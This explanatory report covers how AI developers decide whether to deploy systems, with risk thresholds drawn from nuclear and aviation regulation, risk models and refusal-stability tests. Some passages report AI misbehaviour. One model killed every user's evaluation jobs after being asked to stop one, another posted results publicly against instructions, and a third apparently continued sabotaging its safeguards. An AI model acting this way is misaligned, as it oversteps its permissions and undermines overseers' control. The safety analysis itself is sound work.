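# Deciding whether to deploy an AI system: the stability, prediction and verification evidence that should be required, and how to make the requirement binding

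## What a deployment gate is and what evidence it can use

A deployment gate is a checkpoint before a developer gives people access to a new AI system. The system may not pass until someone judges that stated evidence about its behaviour meets a stated standard. Nuclear regulators have used comparable gates for decades, but AI developers are still building theirs and revise them often.

In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic had a first usable version of Claude Mythos Preview, a large language model, and wanted to give it to its own staff. Staff had received earlier models as soon as the results of tests during training looked acceptable. This model was a larger step up in ability than most of its predecessors, so Anthropic delayed wide staff use for 24 hours while specialists in alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend), interpretability (what happens inside it) and security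 ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. Research leaders reviewed the specialists' single combined recommendation, and staff gained access on 24 February.

Outside the company, however, Anthropic gave the model only to a small number of partners, for defensive work. Testing had shown that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, an ability as useful to attackers as to defenders. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, did not require this restriction.

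A gate can also lead to a delay. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced such delays on 30 November 2026. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company delayed pretraining its next model, the long first phase of training, by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and improve its alignment. No incident had prompted the delay, and the company was prepared to extend it. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

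### Activation, and how far it can be undone

Activation means switching a system on for a new group of users, including the developer's own staff, or for a new kind of use. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for linking test results to deployment decisions, calls what is activated a configured system: the model together with its prompts, tools, permissions, data, safeguards and setting. One model can have several configurations. For example, Anthropic (2026) released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as two configurations of the same model. By this definition, a company that lets its public chatbot make payments for the first time is activating a new system, even if the underlying model has not changed.

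Activation happens at successive points, and the developer's power to reverse it shrinks along the way.

| Activation point | What is new | What the developer can undo |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing a training run | The model goes on acting in training environments, often with tools | The developer can stop the run and go back to an earlier saved version |
| Use by staff | The model can reach the company's own code, data and computers | The developer can withdraw access within hours |
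| Limited release | Selected partners or customers use the model in their own systems | The developer can withdraw access, with some disruption to partners |
| General release | Anyone can sign up, including people who intend harm | The developer can withdraw access, at a high cost to those who depend on it |
| Release of the weights | Anyone can copy, alter and run the model | Almost nothing, since copies stay in circulation |

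A training run belongs in this list because in reinforcement learning a model learns by acting and receiving scores, and it may run code while it does so. After an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code. By September the company had gone further, and its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI also required an alignment evaluation of its Astra model before broader internal deployment. A new kind of use can need a gate even when the users stay the same. Lotz describes an experimental rule at Anthropic that makes the company wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it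 in research on more capable successors.

Withdrawing access does not reverse what a system did while it was on. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, built to work alone for long periods, that misbehaved in ways the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI could fully reverse the activation by pausing staff access, and it restored limited access after building new tests and monitoring. But the model had also posted a research result publicly against its instructions, and although OpenAI closed the post quickly, other people had already built on the result. That leak did little harm, but if the post had contained customer data, switching the model off would not have undone the disclosure.

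### Hazard, likelihood, severity and risk

A hazard is anything about a system or its setting that could lead to harm. An AI agent with permission to delete customer records is a hazard even if it has never deleted one wrongly. Likelihood is the probability that the harm occurs over a stated number of uses or period of time, and severity is how bad the harm would be. Risk combines likelihood and severity. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) assesses risk by asking which accidents are possible, how probable each one is, and how much harm each would do.

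The NRC's *Risk Assessment in Regulation* uses everyday examples to show that risk depends on both the probability and the severity of harm. Climbing Everest carries a high probability of serious injury, so the risk is very high. A parachute that fails to open is just as serious, but precautions make it improbable, so the overall risk is moderate. A unicyclist falls often but is seldom much hurt, so the risk is low. AI developers have begun to estimate the same two quantities. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the severity and probability of harm from offensive hacking, loss of control over a model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

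For an AI system it helps to split likelihood in two, because a failure is not yet a harm. An agent may issue a wrong payment that a human reviewer stops. Srivastava writes the expected loss from one use as

expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F) × E(S | F and H)

Here P(F) is the probability of a failure, P(H | F) is the probability that the failure gets past the controls and does harm, and E(S | F and H) is the average severity of that harm. Each factor needs its own evidence. Tests of the agent help estimate P(F), while estimating P(H | F) requires someone to deliberately cause failures and check whether the reviewer catches them.

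The formula leaves out two things that a gate has to consider. First, harm can occur without a failure, when someone misuses a system that works as designed or when the intended behaviour is itself harmful. Second, a low expected loss can include a small chance of disaster. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 billion has the same expected loss as a certain loss of $1,000, but few organisations would treat them alike. Srivastava therefore asks for a separate assessment of the worst plausible case wherever the consequences could be severe or irreversible, even when the expected loss is low.

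### Evidence, standard and decision

The phrase "it passed its safety tests" conflates the evidence, the standard and the decision. Evidence is what someone observed or proved, such as the number of failures in a given number of trials under specified conditions. A standard is the level the evidence has to reach. It may be a risk threshold, which limits how likely a given amount of harm may be. It may also be a capability threshold, like those in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which marks a level of ability that meaningfully increases the risk of severe harm. The decision is made by a named person or body, who authorises a use for certain people and a certain time, or declines to.

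If a system completes 299 independent trials, drawn from realistic conditions, without a failure, evaluators can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 1 in 100, according to Srivastava's figures. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 with the same confidence takes 2,995 trials without a failure. Whether the evidence is sufficient therefore depends on the threshold. Evaluators should fix it before they test, because anyone who sees the results first can choose a threshold that the results happen to satisfy.

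Meeting the standard still leaves the decision open. Srivastava lists five possible outcomes: deploy, restrict, escalate to a higher authority, remediate, or stop. A claim without adequate evidence counts as unresolved, not as safe. The scheme is a proposal, and Srivastava has not tested whether it leads to better decisions, but separating the standard from the decision is useful for reading real cases. Anthropic's account of the 24-hour review lists the assessments and identifies who reviewed the findings, but it gives no pass mark. An outsider can therefore see the evidence and the decision, but not what result would have kept the model from staff. For general release, the company's written standard did not require a refusal, but its leaders refused anyway.

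### Stability, prediction and verification

Stability evidence shows whether a system behaves the same way when someone repeats or rewords a request, when time passes, or when the developer updates the system. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so an agent that handles a refund correctly on Monday may get the identical request wrong on Tuesday. OpenAI replayed situations in which its long-running model had misbehaved, this time with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged what they missed to be of low severity. It also cautioned that a replay may not reproduce the same unwanted action, partly through chance and partly because the rebuilt environment is never an exact copy. A single replay without misbehaviour is therefore weak evidence that the fault is gone.

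Prediction means estimating how often a system will fail in use. During the 24-hour review, Anthropic ran Claude Mythos Preview on a week of real prompts that staff had earlier given to coding agents. This is about as close to the coming use as a test can get. The review as a whole found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. When staff then used the model, there were a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. In one, a researcher asked the model to end a single evaluation job, and it ended similar jobs belonging to every user.

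The prediction failed where the test conditions differed most from the real ones. Anthropic gives three reasons. The worst behaviour was rare, so finding it would have taken a great many transcripts. It arose in very long sessions, which the automated tests reproduce poorly. And the group of testers, kept small for safety, could not supply the variety of tasks that the whole staff later brought.

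Verification covers what someone has proved or independently confirmed. For example, if all of an agent's refunds go through a separate program that rejects any payment over $100, an engineer can prove that the program enforces the limit, and the proof holds whatever the model writes. The proof does not rule out a $50 refund to the wrong customer. Where proof is not possible, the next best evidence is confirmation by someone other than the builder. Srivastava grades confirmation by its independence, from self-assessment by the building team up to assessment by an external party with no commercial stake in the result, and adds that independence does not by itself make evidence correct. External evaluation can reveal problems that are unwelcome to the developer. External evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview placed it partway through a task in which it had apparently begun to sabotage its safeguards,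 and it was more than twice as likely as earlier models to continue.

Developers rely on some of these kinds of evidence much more than others. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) covers fixed test sets, monitoring during training and during use by staff, deployment simulation (replaying real past conversations with a candidate model), and audits in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. All of these methods observe samples of behaviour, and none of them provides a proof.

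### Risk-informed and risk-based decisions

A deployment gate cannot wait for certainty. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, "We can never reduce risks to precisely zero." Nuclear regulators accepted this long ago and then had to decide how much weight to give an estimate of risk. The NRC's *Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Regulation* (1999) distinguishes a risk-based approach, in which regulators decide solely on the numerical result of a risk assessment, from a risk-informed one, in which they also consider other inputs. These include engineering judgement, safety margins and defence in depth, which means successive protections arranged so that safety never depends on any single one.

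The Commission declined to endorse the risk-based approach, mainly because the assessments were uncertain and might be incomplete, since a calculation leaves out any accident that nobody thought of. It did allow calculated probabilities to be used to show compliance with particular criteria, such as radiation dose limits. White (2024), in *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, found that for decades overall risk figures had informed the regulator's decisions without being formal requirements. A rule then under discussion would have made such a figure compulsory for new reactors, but White argued that the figure could not provide adequate assurance without other safety limits.

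The completeness problem is probably worse for AI. Reactor engineers know the components of their plant and have decades of operating records. By contrast, a risk figure calculated at the end of Anthropic's 24-hour review would have left out the long sessions in which the worst incidents later occurred. But there is also a serious argument against letting people weigh a number against other considerations, because they could then dismiss it, especially as a launch date approaches. Anthropic concedes that its judgements of what its models can do rest increasingly on subjective assessment.

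A reasonable compromise is to use the estimated failure rate to block a deployment but never to authorise one. Srivastava's rules take roughly this approach. They bar full deployment if the evidence on a high-consequence claim cannot show that the failure rate is below the threshold. If the evidence can show this, the system still needs a named authoriser, an expiry date, controls that work outside the model, and evidence that does not come only from the team that built it.

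### An invented service

In a hypothetical case, a company plans a service in which an AI agent will handle 1 billion tasks a year. The operator accepts at most 0.01 expected serious incidents per authorised period (the time one approval lasts), which means about one period in a hundred would have an incident. One in 10,000 forbidden actions leads to a serious incident, because controls stop most of them and many of the others do little damage.

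The figure of a billion tasks is a forecast of use, which the operator can cap if necessary. The 0.01 is a standard, which no experiment could show to be right or wrong. The 1 in 10,000 is an estimate of how often failures cause harm, and it needs separate evidence, because if the true figure were 1 in 1,000, the expected number of incidents would be ten times higher. A risk-based gate would allow deployment as soon as the calculated total was below 0.01. A risk-informed gate would also require, for instance, that staff can halt the agent quickly and that a separate program limits its spending.

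How often the agent will take a forbidden action is still unknown. At a billion tasks a year, an agent that did so in only one task in a million would still do it 1,000 times a year.

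## How much harm is acceptable, and what failure rate that allows

The operator of the invented service can work out the highest failure rate it could accept before anyone tests the agent. The expected number of serious incidents is the number of tasks, times the share of tasks in which the agent takes a forbidden action, times the share of forbidden actions that lead to a serious incident. The operator has a figure for everything here except the agent's failure rate, so it can divide:

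allowed failure rate = 0.01 / (1,000,000,000 × 0.0001) = 0.0000001

If one approval lasts a year, the agent may take a forbidden action in at most 1 task in 10 million. That is 100 forbidden actions a year. Each has 1 chance in 10,000 of causing a serious incident, which gives the 0.01 expected incidents that the operator accepts.

Converting the limit on harm into an allowed rate of forbidden actions matters because nobody can test the limit on harm directly. An operator would have to run the service for centuries to learn whether serious incidents happen about once in a hundred years. Forbidden actions are far more common, and an evaluator can count them in a sample of tasks.

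The answer also depends on how long each approval lasts. If each lasted three months, the agent would handle 250 million tasks per approval, and the same limit would allow 1 forbidden action in 2.5 million tasks. Over a year, the four approvals would add up to 0.04 expected incidents. An operator could therefore make its standard four times weaker by renewing its approval every three months instead of every year, so a limit on harm should be set for a fixed period.

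The calculation takes the 0.01 as given, but someone has to choose such a limit, and other industries have been doing so for decades.

### Numerical goals in nuclear power and aviation

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goal is that, for an average person living near a nuclear plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. This limit is usually given as 5 in 10 million a year for someone within a mile of the site (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026, *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment*). No one could confirm so small a risk by watching a plant, so the regulator mainly uses substitute goals that engineers can check by calculation: at most 1 core damage accident in 10,000 reactor-years, and at most 1 large early release of radioactive material in 100,000. If a country had 100 reactors that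 each just met the core damage goal, it would have one such accident a century on average.

Other countries use similar figures but give them different legal force. Gordon and colleagues summarise a survey by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, with contributions from more than twenty regulators and technical safety organisations. These are some of its entries:

| Who set the figure | Event | Highest frequency per reactor-year | Force |
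|---|---|---|---|
| US regulator | Core damage | 1 in 10,000 | Objective |
| US regulator | Large early release | 1 in 100,000 | Objective |
| Swiss law, existing plants | Core damage | 1 in 10,000 | Limit |
| Finnish regulator, new plants | Core damage | 1 in 100,000 | Limit |
| Dutch regulator, all plants | Core damage | 1 in 1,000,000 | Limit |

A nuclear plant that misses a safety objective may still be allowed to run, but one that exceeds a limit is meant to stop. Belgium, Germany and Spain have mature nuclear safety regimes whose regulators set no numerical criteria. In the UK, new sites should keep the yearly risk of death for people off site below 1 in 10,000, and the regulator will generally not press for further reductions once the risk is under 1 in a million. Between such figures, many industries require risk to be as low as reasonably practicable, which means the operator keeps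 reducing it until the cost of doing so is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

The best-known figure comes from aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) traces this figure to a 1988 US Federal Aviation Administration document. To apply the requirement to individual parts, engineers examine every function of the aircraft, judge how critical it is and assign it an acceptable failure probability (Levy and Perl, 2026, *Bounding the Black Box*).

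A numerical limit means little without the event it counts and the unit of use, so these numbers can't be compared directly with the allowed rate for the invented agent. The agent's figure is a hundred times higher than aviation's, but it limits forbidden actions per task, nearly all of which do no serious harm, while the aviation figure limits catastrophes per hour. The operator's limit on serious incidents is 1 in 100 billion tasks.

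The limit also needs to state which harms it covers. Koessler and colleagues give an example from US rocket launches, where regulators once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million, which left the total about the same. If the invented operator's limit of 0.01 covers wrong payments and leaked customer data together, it is stricter than a limit of 0.01 for each.

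Koessler and colleagues found that regulators set the acceptable level of risk in three main ways. Some look at risks that people already accept, such as driving. Others weigh costs against benefits, though few have done so systematically. Most appear to have copied another industry or country, which may be why so many use the same limit of 1 in a million a year for one person's risk of death. Limits for large accidents vary much more, and the acceptable frequency of an event that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year, depending on the industry and country. Engineering alone can hardly explain so wide a range. The figures reflect what each society was willing to tolerate, and the invented operator's 0.01 is also a judgment about how much harm to tolerate. It needs to be justified to the people who would suffer the incidents, and others could do that more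 neutrally than the operator.

### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

Most companies that build the most advanced AI models have not started by setting a limit on harm. Koessler and colleagues compare three kinds of threshold that a developer or regulator could use alone or together.

A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Anyone with the training records can check the amount, and a developer can forecast it before training starts. But computation is only loosely related to a model's abilities, which are only loosely related to harm. Koessler and colleagues would use compute only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

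A company might set a capability threshold at the ability to give a novice working instructions for a biological weapon. Evaluators can test for this ability, though less easily than they can add up computation. Whether harm follows also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, whether they can access it, and how well society has prepared.

One example of a risk threshold is a rule that the likelihood of criminals using a system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. Risk thresholds put different dangers on one scale, so a company can avoid spending heavily on a small risk while neglecting a large one. Developers remain free to choose the cheapest safeguard that works. A limit written down in advance is also harder to change to suit a finished model.

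A strict limit on risk depends on an estimate of that risk, which is hard to make because there are few past incidents to learn from and no one fully understands why the models fail. The limit also gives a company a reason to produce low estimates, which outsiders will find hard to challenge because they depend so much on judgement. As a partial remedy, Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about separate steps towards the harm, so that no assessor controls the total estimate.

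They recommend combining the two approaches. A company should first define risk thresholds, then use them to work out what level of ability, with which safeguards, would make the risk unacceptable. That level becomes its capability threshold. Day-to-day decisions should rest mainly on the capability threshold, because evaluators can measure ability more reliably than risk. For now, risk estimates should inform decisions without determining them, and should gain weight as they improve.

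The industry took up the last part of this advice more readily than the first. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, calls capability thresholds an effective compromise. They are closer to actual harm than compute thresholds, and developers can measure them even while risk estimates remain uncertain. The Forum points out that aviation could base its risk thresholds on accident data and well-understood types of failure, whereas AI developers have little historical data, may face new kinds of failure, and cannot easily model how people and institutions will react. It adds that choosing an acceptable risk involves value judgements that companies should not make alone, and concedes that a capability threshold can fail to account for how people will use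 a system after release.

The Forum's members have an interest in this preference because a risk threshold would bind their companies. But Koessler and colleagues, writing from a research centre, had reached a similar conclusion about day-to-day decisions. The main difference is whether anyone states the limit on harm that the capability threshold is supposed to follow from. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 3% for defining its risk tolerance. The company promised to bring risk to an "appropriate" or "acceptable" level without saying what that was. The assessment recommended stating a maximum risk, ideally as a probability and a severity, such as economic damage or lives lost. The following spring, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still found that acceptance criteria for the most advanced models were mostly capability thresholds.

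A company can show that a model crossed a threshold and that the required safeguards are in place, but without a limit on acceptable harm, it cannot say whether those safeguards are sufficient. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) object in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* that nobody knows how far the safeguards reduce the risk unless someone measures it.

Companies also disagree about the baseline for measuring added risk. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes two options. A company can compare its model with the world at a fixed date, as Anthropic did in June 2025 when it used a 2023 baseline to assess risk before safeguards. Or it can ask what its model adds to whatever is already available, as Meta did with its test of "net new" outcomes. With a fixed date, a careful company must still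 meet its standard after a careless rival has released something equally dangerous. A moving baseline avoids this but permits what the Forum calls risk creep. If ten companies in turn each release a model that raises the yearly chance of a disaster by 0.1 percentage points, every release looks minor, but together they raise it by a full percentage point.

A capability threshold would be of little help for the invented service. Capability thresholds suit dangers that grow with ability, such as help with weapons. The operator worries that the agent will pay the wrong person, and a more able agent may well do that less often. The operator is also better placed than the developer of a general-purpose model to set a risk threshold and derive a failure rate from it, because it knows the service's tasks, volume and controls and the developer does not.

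### Setting the limit before the test

Levy and Perl propose two stages. First, a competent authority publicly sets an acceptable failure probability and the operating conditions under which it must hold, including the variations in wording, formatting or sensor noise that the system will encounter. Engineers then test whether the system stays within that probability under those conditions. For this testing, Levy and Perl suggest RoMA, a statistical method that makes small random changes to inputs and estimates how often the output goes wrong.

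Levy and Perl compare the first stage to setting a speed limit. A society that permits a certain speed accepts the accidents that come with it, and it can't make that choice by measuring cars. Once the authority publishes both figures, anyone can repeat the test and confirm or overturn the result. The developer must test again after any material update, or if the system moves outside its approved conditions. According to Levy and Perl, no major jurisdiction had set such a probability for AI by April 2026.

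They also show how to divide a limit among different situations. The total failure rate is roughly the sum, over all situations, of how often the situation arises times how often the system fails in it. Suppose that 99% of the invented agent's tasks are routine, and that it fails in 1 routine task in 20 million and 1 unusual task in 200,000. Its overall failure rate is then just under 1 in 10 million, which meets the limit, although it fails a hundred times as often on unusual tasks. A failure rate should be stated with its operating conditions, because it can change even when the agent does not. If the share of unusual tasks rises from 1% to 5%, for example, this agent's overall rate roughly triples and exceeds the limit.

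The scheme's second stage is weaker than its first. Levy and Perl illustrate it with an automatic braking system that has to recognise pedestrians despite glare, a scratched lens or sensor noise, but they report no measurements. They adopt aviation's limit of 1 in a billion per hour, while their test counts errors per altered image, so someone would still have to convert one into the other. They bound the error with Hoeffding's inequality, a general formula for how far a sample average may be from the true average, and acknowledge that it is conservative. For a margin of 1 in a billion at 99% confidence, it requires more than 2 billion billion samples, so the braking system cannot be certified this way. They also warn that an authority could choose the wrong operating conditions, so that the certificate would show compliance with a flawed standard. These problems are not reasons against fixing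 the limit first, which an operator can do whatever test it uses afterwards.

### Building a risk model

The operator needs a risk model to support the 1 in 10,000 in its calculation. A risk model describes how the agent's behaviour could lead to harm and estimates how likely that is. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes two parts to the work, which in AI have often been done separately. Analysts first set out the scenarios, each a chain of events from a source of danger to a concrete harm. They then estimate how likely each step is and how bad the outcome would be. Both parts are needed, because probabilities estimated without scenarios leave out whole routes to harm, and a decision-maker can't compare the scenarios without knowing how likely they are.

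In one scenario for the invented service, the agent sends a customer's money to the wrong account. An event tree starts from this event and branches at each point where something could stop the harm.

1. The spending program checks the payment. It stops 95% of wrong payments and lets 5% through.
2. A human reviewer looks at what the program let through. The reviewer stops 95% of these and misses 5%.
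3. The bank tries to recover the money. In 4% of the remaining cases it fails and the loss is large enough to count as serious.

Multiplying along the branch that ends in harm gives 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. Analysts can also work backwards with a fault tree, starting from the harm and identifying the combinations of failures that could have caused it. This may reveal a route that the event tree missed, such as an intruder using a stolen staff password to approve payments. A complete model would add up the results of many scenarios.

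Each percentage in the tree is conditional on the steps before it. The reviewer's 5% must therefore be the share missed among payments that the program has already let through, which are likely to be the harder cases. If the reviewer relies on the same customer records as the program, both will make the same mistake when those records are wrong. If the reviewer in fact misses half of what gets past the program, the result is 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000, which is ten times the estimate that assumed the two controls work independently.

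The percentages should come from records or experiments where these exist. Otherwise, analysts ask experts, using a set procedure because unaided judgement is prone to known biases. For instance, people tend to overestimate the probability of events they can easily recall. In the Delphi method, experts give their estimates separately, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. Analysts should also ask each expert for a range and how confident they are that the truth lies within it, because an expert who answers only "5%" hasn't said whether 15% would surprise them.

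The analysts then carry these ranges through to the result, usually by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws one value for each step from its range, multiplies them, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a spread of possible answers. Suppose the experts are 90% confident in each of the three percentages to within a factor of three, the errors are unrelated, and the uncertainty in each percentage follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The share of forbidden actions that cause a serious incident then has a 90% range from about 1 in 67,000 to 1 in 1,500.

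The average of that spread is about 1 in 5,000, twice the original estimate, because the share can be several times higher than expected but cannot fall below zero. The expected number of incidents depends on this average, so the operator should allow only about 1 forbidden action in 20 million tasks, half the rate it first calculated. If the same optimism affected all three estimates, the correction would be larger.

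### What risk models for AI have produced so far

The nuclear industry pioneered this kind of modelling on a large scale with the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975. The methods became more widely used after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, in which equipment failures and human errors combined in a way that was hard to foresee with older analyses. AI developers lack both the operating records and the well-understood components that these methods rely on.

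Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, try to adapt the nuclear and aerospace methods to these conditions. Assessors work through a list of the system's capabilities, areas of knowledge and means of acting on the world, and ask what hazards each could lead to, so that they don't assess only the dangers people already talk about. They then trace the paths from there to harm in society, working both forwards and backwards, and record the evidence and assumptions behind every estimate. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

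Assessors choose a probability band, typically one order of magnitude wide, because exact figures would need a history of accidents that does not exist. Touzet and colleagues describe a severity scale with six levels, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and a likelihood scale with nine. To place a misuse scenario, an assessor multiplies the probability that the capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it if it exists, and the probability that the misuse leads to harm. Bands suit the evidence but are coarse for a deployment gate. If the operator's estimate is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, its allowed failure rate is between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100 million, and the operator still has to decide which limit to enforce.

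Murray and colleagues went further and put numbers on nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each, they calculated the expected economic damage per year as

number of attackers × attacks per attacker × probability of success × damage per successful attack

They split the probability of success into steps, such as gaining entry to a network and moving through it, and assumed that an attacker must succeed at every step. They used past incidents and expert review to set a baseline in which attackers get no significant help from AI. They then estimated how each factor would change if attackers had an AI able to solve particular tasks from two benchmarks, Cybench (40 hacking puzzles) and BountyBench (40 real software flaws).

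The researchers approached 43 security experts for these estimates, and nine took part. The nine worked on a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, in two rounds with a discussion in between. That scenario alone required about 50 estimates from each expert, every one with a range and reasons. To cover all nine scenarios, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five different security experts, and a human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

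In seven of the nine scenarios, the expected damage was higher with the best AI of the time than without it, and higher still with an AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks. In some scenarios the increase came mainly from more attackers or more attacks, and in others mainly from each attack being more likely to succeed or more damaging.

AI appeared to reduce the damage in two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware against large companies, but this result deserves little trust. The simulated experts predicted that 2025 tools would sometimes hinder skilled attackers, which is possible. But their ranges were also narrower and more even than the baseline's, which lowered the calculated average regardless of what they predicted about AI. They also gave estimates as much as 70% lower than human experts did for quantities such as the number of attackers, though their probabilities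 were within 6% of the humans' on average. In the ransomware scenario, multiplying all the estimates together could give an increase in risk more than ten times as large with the human estimates as with the simulated ones.

The human estimates had faults too. One expert gave a value three times lower than the no-AI baseline, apparently without considering the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The numbers are also out of date, because the best AI in the study dates from October 2025 and solved 55% of Cybench, well short of what Claude Mythos Preview could do by early 2026. The results for an AI that solves both benchmarks, which was hypothetical at the time, are probably more relevant now.

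### A tenfold error, and the charge of false precision

If experts can differ by a factor of ten on a well-studied crime, the invented operator should expect its own 1 in 10,000 to be uncertain by at least as much. The effect on the failure rate is proportional:

| Forbidden actions that cause a serious incident | Allowed failure rate | Expected incidents a year if the agent fails in 1 task in 10 million |
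|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million tasks | 0.001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million tasks | 0.01 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million tasks | 0.1 |

In the last row, an agent that had passed its test as planned would cause a serious incident about once in ten years instead of once in a hundred. The test would not reveal the error, because it counts forbidden actions and the error concerns what happens after them.

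Critics can fairly say that a figure such as "1 in 10 million" implies more knowledge than anyone has. Touzet and colleagues, who favour quantification, warn that people give numbers too much weight, especially precise-looking ones, even when their accuracy is doubtful. Koessler and colleagues fear that companies could exploit this to make the result they want look plausible. The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, goes further and does not accept probabilistic assessments as grounds for certifying a submarine, because no one can verify them. Engineers must instead present evidence that others can check, such as measurements and tests of materials.

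Murray and colleagues reply that a published number lets experts pinpoint where they disagree. Two people who both call a risk "low" may mean probabilities that differ by a factor of a thousand, and they will not find out until they write them down. An operator that switches on the agent without calculating the rate of incidents still accepts some rate, but one that nobody can examine. Koessler and colleagues make the same point about AI companies, which already decide how much risk is acceptable each time they release a model.

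This reply justifies writing the number down, but a pass doesn't prove that the system is safe, since the calculation may still be incomplete. The five fields that Touzet and colleagues surveyed (nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines) all combine probabilities with requirements that hold however unlikely the event. An airliner must be able to climb safely if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, even if engines almost never fail. Banks must show that they would survive a severe recession specified by their regulator. For the invented service, the spending limit and the ability to halt the agent would be such requirements.

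The operator can also replace the weakest guesses with measurements. Testing the 1 in 10,000 figure directly would take tens of thousands of staged failures, but the event tree breaks it into shares of a few per cent, which take far fewer to check. The estimate that mattered most was how many wrong payments the reviewer misses after the program has let them through. If the operator slips 100 such payments into the reviewer's normal work, a reviewer who misses 5% will let about 5 through, and one who misses half will let through about 50. Until the operator has run that trial, it has no good reason to prefer 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million, and should hold the agent to the stricter figure.

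## Measuring whether behaviour is stable

The operator of the invented service allows at most one forbidden action per 10 million to 100 million tasks. Test results can show whether the agent meets that limit only if it behaves in service as it did in the test. Engineers check this by changing one thing at a time. They repeat a request, alter its wording, let the agent run for longer, or move it to a new setting. An agent can be steady in one of these respects and erratic in another, so each needs its own measure.

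### Repeating the same request

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open models, 20 times each, using four temperatures and five random seeds. Temperature controls how much chance enters into a model's choice of words, and a seed is the starting number for its random choices. Another model labelled each reply as a refusal, partial help or full help. Depending on the model tested, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label.

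Larsen summarises this with a stability index:

stability index = tries with the most common label / all tries

One request for a copyrighted passage produced 10 refusals, 7 partial answers and 3 full ones, which gives an index of 0.5. Copyright requests got the least consistent responses, with 89% scoring below 0.8, while no self-harm requests scored that low. Larsen attributes the variation to training that leaves it unclear what counts as harm. If that is right, the hypothetical operator should run the most repeat tests on cases where its refund policy is vague.

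Some of the variation came from the grader. When one model gave exactly the same reply five times, the grader still gave mixed labels for 9 of 154 requests. A second grader also labelled replies from two of the models. For those two, counting only replies on which both graders agreed reduced the share of requests that changed label from 26.8% to 17.5%, although this filter may also have removed some real variation. An operator should run the grader several times on identical replies before attributing variation to the agent.

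For one model, Llama 3.1 8B, a single try matched the majority label of all 20 tries in 92.5% of cases, and ten tries matched it in 97.8%. Larsen recommends more repeats at higher temperatures on this basis. A deployment gate should instead be based on the elicitation probability, the chance that one fixed request produces the unwanted behaviour, because the majority label hides rare failures. An agent that refuses a forbidden payment 19 times and makes it once has an index of 0.95 and a majority label of "refusal", but it will still make that payment about once in every 20 requests. Anyone who can retry will eventually get the unwanted behaviour. Where Larsen saw full help at least once, the median number of tries needed to get it was two.

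Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, estimated this probability for four models, including GPT-4o, a commercial model from 2024, on 90 risky requests with up to 100 tries of each. The models had scored between about 0.77 and 0.99 out of 1 on a conventional test with three tries per request. With more tries, every model failed on requests that had produced no failures in the conventional test.

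More tries are bound to have this effect whenever the chance of failure is above zero. They should not change the average failure rate, which three tries on each of many requests can already estimate, though less precisely. But they help show which requests the agent fails on. Two agents could each fail 1% of the time, one because it has a 1% chance of failing on any request, and the other because it always fails on one request in a hundred. The operator could use a simple rule to block the requests the second agent fails on, but no such rule would help with the first.

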